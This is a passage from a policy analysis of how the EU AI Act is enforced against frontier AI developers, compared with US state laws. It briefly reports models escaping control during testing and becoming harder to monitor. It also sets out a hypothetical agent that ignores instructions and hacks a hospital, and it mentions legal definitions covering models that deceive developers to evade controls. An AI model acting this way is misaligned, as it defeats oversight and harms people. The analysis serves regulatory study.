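In October, Punto Informatico described the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as an investigation, listing the same subjects as the August requests: security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In November, Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possibility, according to ECO's Portuguese news report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Commission was therefore probably still gathering information and had not opened formal proceedings.

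Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had replied to the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing their answers. On Friday 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents during testing. According to a Commission spokesperson quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these questions were a formal request under Article 91, with the threat of a fine, or part of the dialogue.

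Virkkunen's account was less reassuring than the one officials gave in July, when they stressed that both companies had told the Commission first. She said that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Any system that relies on companies to report their own incidents can miss those the companies don't notice. A fine can punish a company for hiding an incident, but it does little about one the company has missed. The August questions about monitoring could be more useful, because a company that watches its models closely should discover more incidents itself.

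No later action against a model provider had become public by early December.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff and access?

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 employees in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The safety team is probably the unit that Stan put at 36 people. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for its new enforcement work, which would increase the Office's staff by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

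Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The whole Office has fewer than that today. Headcount is only a rough guide to capacity, because a small team that can run difficult evaluations may be worth more than a much larger one that can only read them.

The Office has also sought outside expertise. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to help with testing and evaluating models. The European Commission lists him as a member of the Scientific Panel. At a special meeting on 9 October, the panel discussed models that escape control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission has also invited bids from contractors for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents.

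Access to models was a problem before August. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos but had not obtained access. Britain's AI Security Institute was then the only government body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly.

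The Commission can now demand access under Article 92, but only for an evaluation that meets the article's conditions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has tested important models itself but does not have this power. A company may also want to cooperate but be unable to, as when an American export stop delayed ENISA's testing, and a formal demand from the Commission would not remove that obstacle.

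### Pressure to act and pressure to hold back

Shortly before the powers took effect, SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She said the Office could start with cyber risks but should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

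The US government was pushing against enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine under the AI Act could provoke a similar response, because most of the leading model developers are American. The threat did not stop the AI Office from sending requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has made the Commission more cautious about the next steps.

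In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them, among others. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, withdrawals and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

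The Commission says it starts with dialogue partly because this helps companies improve their practices. The law gives some support for this order, since the Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if it lacks sufficient information. Starting with dialogue also suits the Office because it has a few dozen specialists, who would learn little from an evaluation without first knowing what to look for.

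Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, less than four months after the strictest duties began for the largest online platforms. It fined the company €120 million only in December 2025. Christoph argues that the early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. By comparison, the Commission has been a little slow under the AI Act, where it has opened no formal proceedings after four months. The lack of a fine by this point is unremarkable.

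The AI Office has less reason to wait with the escaped models than with missing paperwork. If the Act covers a model, Article 92 lets the Office test it to investigate a systemic risk without first showing that the company's answers were inadequate. If the answers to the November questions still don't give the Commission a clear account of what happened, it will be hard to justify asking more questions instead of evaluating the models.

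## How do the EU rules compare with those of California, New York and other governments?

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely mainly on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU requires developers to reduce the risks, and it is the only one of the four governments that can demand access to a model for testing or order it off the market.

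### Three state laws from one template

California enacted its law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains. Illinois followed in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from Illinois's requirement for outside audits, and many of their definitions have identical wording.

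Lawyers disagree about how uniform the California, New York and Illinois laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The first description is more accurate for developers of frontier models, since a company that meets New York's reporting deadline and Illinois's audit rule has done most of what California requires.

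The table compares the EU rules with the amended state laws, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "Code" marks EU measures from the voluntary Code of Practice.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
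| Threshold | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Who has the main duties | Every provider of such a model | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Safety framework | Yes (Code) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| What is public | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary (Code) | The framework, and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
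| What only the regulator sees | Full framework and Model Report (Code), incident reports | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | As in California |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days (Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Evaluators test the model, with exceptions (Code) | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit, from 2028 |
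| Whistleblowers | EU directive, anonymous channel to the AI Office | Ban on retaliation against safety staff, anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the Act | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No | No |
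| Date of effect | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework and audit January 2028 |

The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU threshold but only 38% of the American one. Because of this difference alone, its developer would have all the duties in Article 55 and none under the state laws.

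The states' main duties also depend on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that has trained a huge model but sold very little is exempt from them. It must still publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

### Keeping promises and reducing risks

A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the security of unreleased model weights. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

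Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test each model before release, then skips the test to meet a launch date. California's attorney general can seek a penalty for that alone. In the EU, a signatory that did the same would break a commitment, but the Commission would still have to show a breach of Article 55.

If a company's framework leaves out a safety measure, California has no promise to enforce. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. This gives cautious company lawyers a reason to promise little. The EU requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of what they have promised.

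One clear advantage of California's approach is that anyone can read a company's framework and compare it with what the company does. The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including statements to the public. Under the EU rules, most of the same information goes to the AI Office, so outsiders have to trust the Office to notice a weak framework.

None of the three laws includes an equivalent to the EU's power to test models. New York has set up an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which will help a new state office called DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to their models.

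New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, not the model's safety, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering requiring emergency shut-off mechanisms.

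### What does the Illinois audit check?

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a significant new obligation. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its report must identify and explain any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

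This audit checks whether a company followed its framework, so an auditor could truthfully approve a company that followed a weak one. The EU Code's outside evaluators instead test what the model can do. The company itself reviews each year whether it kept to its framework, and the Code does not require an outside check of this. A developer subject to both regimes would therefore face a more complete set of checks than either provides alone.

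### Unreleased models and narrower risks

The state laws avoid much of the EU's uncertainty about unreleased models. They define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, whether or not the model is ever released. Frameworks must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

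However, the states cover far fewer dangers. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
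- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This list does not include large-scale manipulation, which every signatory of the EU Code has to assess. It also excludes cyberattacks in which criminals direct the model at each step, however much damage the attacks do.

Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois are also narrow. They cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work may have to rely on general employment law. New York dropped such protections from the final text of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

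### One incident, four regulators

Suppose the developer later trains a larger model with 2 x 10^26 FLOP and releases it in the EU and throughout the United States. The developer has revenue of several billion dollars and has signed the Code. At 9 am on 6 March 2028, it learns that the model, while working as an agent for a customer, ignored its instructions and broke into the network of a hospital in Lyon. A patient died because doctors could not open her records. The hospital got its systems back the same day.

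| Deadline | Who must receive a report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 9 am | The police or another suitable authority | All three states, if the incident still threatens lives |
| 9 March, 9 am | New York's DIGIT office; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72-hour limit |
| 11 March | The AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days |
| 16 March | The AI Office | Death, 10 days |
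| 21 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15-day limit |

The company could meet both EU deadlines with one report by 11 March. The American reports are due even though the patient died in France, because the state laws cover critical safety incidents involving the developer's frontier models and do not require the harm to occur in the state. The company must also send follow-up reports to the AI Office. The states allow but do not require it to amend its first report.

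If a criminal gang had directed the attack and nobody had been hurt, the developer would still have to report it to the AI Office within five days, but probably not to the states. The same applies to a theft of the model's weights, which the states count as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

The escapes during testing in 2026 are harder to classify. Without deaths or injuries, a state would normally have to rely on the last category in its definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That category applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

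### China, South Korea, Britain and the White House

China controls releases more tightly than the EU does, but its rules are mainly about content. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, it needs the authorities' consent before launch. The measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

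South Korea's rules are closer to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies with very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The compute threshold for these duties is 10^26 FLOP. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

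The United Kingdom has no law of this kind. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models but depends on developers to cooperate. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models.

The US federal government has a voluntary agreement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the accord. Its signatories include Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code.

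### Can one safety framework satisfy several regimes?

A developer can use largely the same framework for the EU and the states, because the EU Code and the state laws cover the same subjects: dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security and who is responsible. The EU version must also set measurable risk tiers, forecast when the company will exceed them and cover manipulation. The American version must also explain how the company handles risks from internal use and applies national and international standards. The developer could send the full document to the AI Office and publish a redacted one for the states, whose laws allow redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

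If a company includes a detailed European commitment in its published American framework, the states can penalise it for breaking that commitment, so it might prefer to publish a shorter document.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and kept its older scaling policy as a separate voluntary document. The company can therefore use one document for several regulators while remaining freer to change its voluntary commitments.

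American law does not recognise compliance with the EU rules. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, and Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole Act if those rules also require independent audits, but none of the three has a similar clause for foreign law. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would treat a developer as meeting certain duties if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act.

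The EU does not formally recognise compliance with American laws either. A company that has not signed the Code could submit the framework it wrote under California's law as evidence of "alternative adequate means", but would also have to meet the EU requirements that the framework does not cover.

### How much do the EU rules add?

The EU rules arguably add little for the largest American developers. These companies already have to publish frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents at home. SB 53's findings state that the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law required it. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which suggests they did not expect it to disrupt their business. The EU Code calls for more detail but lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Commission has not publicly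 used its power to test or withdraw a model.

The opposite argument is that only the EU has substantial powers. A state can punish a company for failing to disclose information, making false statements or breaking its commitments, but it cannot use these laws to make the company adopt a safeguard it never promised. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, about every 26 minutes. The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million and order it to withdraw the model.

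The second argument is stronger on what the law allows, but it is overstated. A public framework that a state can enforce does constrain a company, and so does an annual audit. The state laws are arguably ahead of the EU on unreleased models. The EU's clearest additions are its wider list of risks, its lower threshold and its power to inspect a model without relying on the company's account.

The state laws are also less certain to last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order does not repeal any of them, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national one, American developers would still have to meet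 EU requirements for models they sell in Europe.

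## Do the rules change how frontier developers behave?

The EU rules have made developers give regulators information and have probably widened the range of risks that some companies assess. There is little evidence that the rules have stopped or changed a release. Meanwhile, several leading companies have weakened their voluntary pledges to pause development, and the Code only partly replaces those pledges.

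### What would count as an effect?

The rules have an effect if a developer does something it would not otherwise have done, such as adopting a new test, restricting a model, or telling a regulator something it would have kept to itself. Disclosure is the easiest of these to show. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the AI Office's questions of August 2026, which they would have had little reason to do without the Act. Reporting is still incomplete, since OpenAI failed to report the RubyGems incident, as Soares described.

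Changes to testing or releases are harder to trace because Model Reports are confidential. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example can break into hospital networks, and the developer postpones the release by a month to fix this. The AI Office could read about it in the Model Report, but the public would see only a later launch date. Even if the reason for the delay became public, the developer could say it would have hired the evaluator without the rules.

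That would often be plausible, because the Code's drafters built on practices that companies already had. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The paper looked for precedents and did not test compliance, so a relevant passage may describe something weaker than the measure requires. California also requires safety frameworks, so a new framework could be a response to California's rules or the EU's.

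### How do outsiders grade the companies?

No published study seems to score safety frameworks or system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models) against the final Code. The closest studies use other standards.

In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

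Some of the lowest scores were for arrangements that the Code recommends. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. The researchers graded only what companies had written, so a company could have such an executive without mentioning it. It could also tell the AI Office more than it publishes.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's governance measures but did not score them. OpenAI's executives could reject recommendations from the company's safety advisers, but a board committee could overrule the executives. Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention an audit function, and xAI's did not identify an oversight body. xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter only three weeks before it issued that framework.

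For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The "safety frameworks" grade covers how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
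| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F |

Signatories rank at both the top and the bottom of the table, and the only company whose overall grade rose was Meta, which refused to sign. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last. It got a low grade for safety frameworks partly because it had not published one. The Code does not always require companies to publish even a summary of their framework, so the grade doesn't show that Mistral broke a commitment.

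The table is weak evidence that signing changes behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the Code has no effect. The overall grades also cover matters outside the Code, such as military use of AI. The experts stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could fine anyone, while it was still giving signatories time to adapt. Not all of the experts were neutral about regulation, as Stuart Russell later joined the open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act.

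### Changes that point to Europe

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and EU deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. The timing suggests that legislation influenced these companies, but it doesn't show which legislation did.

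Manipulation can help distinguish the Code's influence from that of the American state laws, because only the Code covers it. Google DeepMind has added manipulation to its framework. When Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, so the framework now covers all four of the Code's mandatory risks.

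Anthropic gave no reason for the difference, and the December announcement may have been incomplete. Google may also have had its own reasons for studying manipulation. Still, the Code is the most obvious explanation for why Anthropic included manipulation in a document it wrote for regulators. This is probably the best public sign that the EU rules have changed what a company assesses.

The evidence on outside testing is less clear. Anthropic says it has worked with the British and American government institutes that test AI models, and with METR. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI used a range of outside testers. But OpenAI's April 2025 framework, published three months before the final Code, already provided for independent testing when the company thought it warranted.

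If the Code affects how companies evaluate their models, they would use outside evaluators for releases that they would previously have evaluated using only their own staff. Comparing how often companies used outside evaluators before and after August 2025 would help, but companies explain why they skipped them mainly in confidential Model Reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks also remain limited. Most frameworks are recent, little information is public and there are no standard audits.

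### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy linked levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model would need. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this pledge was never absolute. From the second version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

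On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

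| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the exception applied | No pledge to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state attackers | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, partly undefined | Public goals, which are not binding |
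| Reasons for going ahead despite the risks | No regular overall report | Risk Report every three to six months |

Williams and Freund were initially critical, and they still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that competitors will copy the retreat. But on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company probably would not have kept. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could have forced an expensive pause.

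The expert panel for the AI Safety Index was harsher, finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Its members called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that voluntary safeguards were eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. Three of the four companies have signed the EU Code, which could be such an alternative if it required them to pause.

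### Did the Code allow the change?

Measure 4.2 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows a signatory to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The measure makes no exception for companies whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic therefore still has a commitment under the Code that it removed from its own policy.

Suppose a signatory's model reaches a risk tier at which its framework requires protection against foreign intelligence services. The company needs another six months to build that protection, and a rival has just released a similar model with weaker security. If the company had each of these policies, it would have different options:

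- Under Anthropic's earlier policy, it would have to pause or use the exception for competitors.
- Under version 3.0, it could release the model and explain why in a Risk Report. If its reasoning relied on the rival's model, its board and a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company would have to approve the report.
- Under the Code, it would have to wait, or find another way to make the risk acceptable.

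However, the company writes the framework and can revise it. Under the Code, it could remove the requirement for stronger security if it could still justify calling the risk acceptable. It would have to explain the change to the AI Office, and might argue that its model adds little risk because the rival's is already available. In July 2026, nearly five months after Anthropic changed its policy, the AI Office said that companies could use that argument only in exceptional circumstances.

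The Code also did not clearly require the protection against state attackers that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation, because companies decide for themselves whether to prepare for such attackers.

The Code placed few constraints on what Anthropic's voluntary policy said. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, so it could remove radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the voluntary policy while still covering them in that framework. It revised the voluntary policy another four times by 8 July. The Code still limited how Anthropic could release a dangerous model, but that limit was only as strict as the company's own criteria for acceptable risk.

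### Can companies still drop their promises?

Supporters of regulation argue that it stops companies from abandoning safety practices when competition increases. Anthropic made this argument for California's law, writing that companies could no longer abandon such commitments "quietly". The argument could also apply to the Code, whose signatories must explain changes to their frameworks. The SaferAI researchers found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without clear justification, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

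But under the Code, developers explain a change to the AI Office, whereas California makes large developers publish their explanations. A company can therefore still make a change under the Code without the public knowing. The Office's experts can constrain companies if they are willing to object, but a company can also leave the Code.

Critics argue that the Code mostly records what companies were already doing. Anthropic gave this view some support when it announced that it would sign, saying it had long championed the Code's principles.

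A rule could change a great deal even if it only made every developer copy its most careful competitors. The SaferAI researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice they found at any of the 12 companies for each criterion.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI predicted a "significant effect by mid-2026". The summer index shows no such effect in the companies' overall grades, though it does record fuller frameworks. Campos expected gradual progress, so the effect may come later than he predicted.

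### Who decides what is good enough?

Another criticism is that providers write the standards and then check their own work. The Code is meant to limit this by requiring "state of the art" methods for several important tasks. However, The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies what makes a practice state of the art, who must help decide, or how to resolve competing claims. The think tank wants a wider group of experts to help develop these methods.

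Companies can weaken their standards together. The SaferAI researchers found that several companies assessed the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. If each company accepts a little more danger because the others have, all their standards can fall without any company making a large change. If the AI Office then looked only at what leading companies do, it could mistake the lowered standards for the state of the art.

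The strongest defence of the Code is that companies do not have the final word. They must give the AI Office reasons and test results, and the Office can compare reports from several developers, which no outside researcher can do. It could ask why one company considers a risk acceptable when another with a similar model does not. But the Office has not publicly tested a model to check what companies tell it.

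### Does the burden deter European developers?

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the cost of testing. Assume that a developer needs four evaluators for each of the Code's four mandatory risks, that each works for 20 business days, and that a day's work costs €1,500:

4 risks x 4 evaluators x 20 days x €1,500 = €480,000

That is about 1% of the cost of a €50 million training run. The full cost would be higher because the calculation excludes outside evaluators, computing power, lawyers and especially security. According to Williams and Freund, the Anthropic executive who led the work on version 3.0 stressed how much effort the company's existing protections had taken.

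Many of these costs do not depend on a company's revenue, so they burden Mistral more than Google. The Code eases this somewhat by letting small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with giving outside researchers access. The chairs also urged the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models, for instance by updating the compute threshold or making it quicker to challenge a classification.

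These concessions do not help a company that is too large to qualify as small but has much less money than its American rivals. Such a company could reasonably decide to keep its models below the threshold. This would be hard to detect, because there is no public record of training runs that never happened.

Mistral's case is weak evidence that the burden is already severe. It signed the whole Code, but its last place in the index suggests that it had not visibly expanded its safety work by June 2026. It may have done more that only the AI Office has seen. The known delays to AI products in Europe do not show a severe burden either, because Articles 53 and 55 may not have caused them.

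### Did EU law contribute to the pauses of 2026?

Developers also paused some training and held back releases in 2026. The Code could have contributed, because signatories must reassess a model after a serious incident and stop if they no longer consider the risks acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, the Trinity College Dublin researcher, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies were following such commitments, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both made.

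Several of the known decisions have explanations other than the EU rules. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used export controls and cited national security.

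In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. His argument doesn't depend on the AI Act. The Commission responded that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace of development. The EU appears to have been responding to a debate about pace that the companies started.

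Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. The Code is stricter because it requires a signatory whose own model is too dangerous to stop even if others do not. The companies have accepted, at least on paper, a duty they consider impractical as a general policy.

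If that duty led either company to pause, its reports to the AI Office should include the reasons. Their answers to the Commission's November questions, which Uuk described, could also show whether the Code influenced those decisions, but the companies have little reason to publish these answers.
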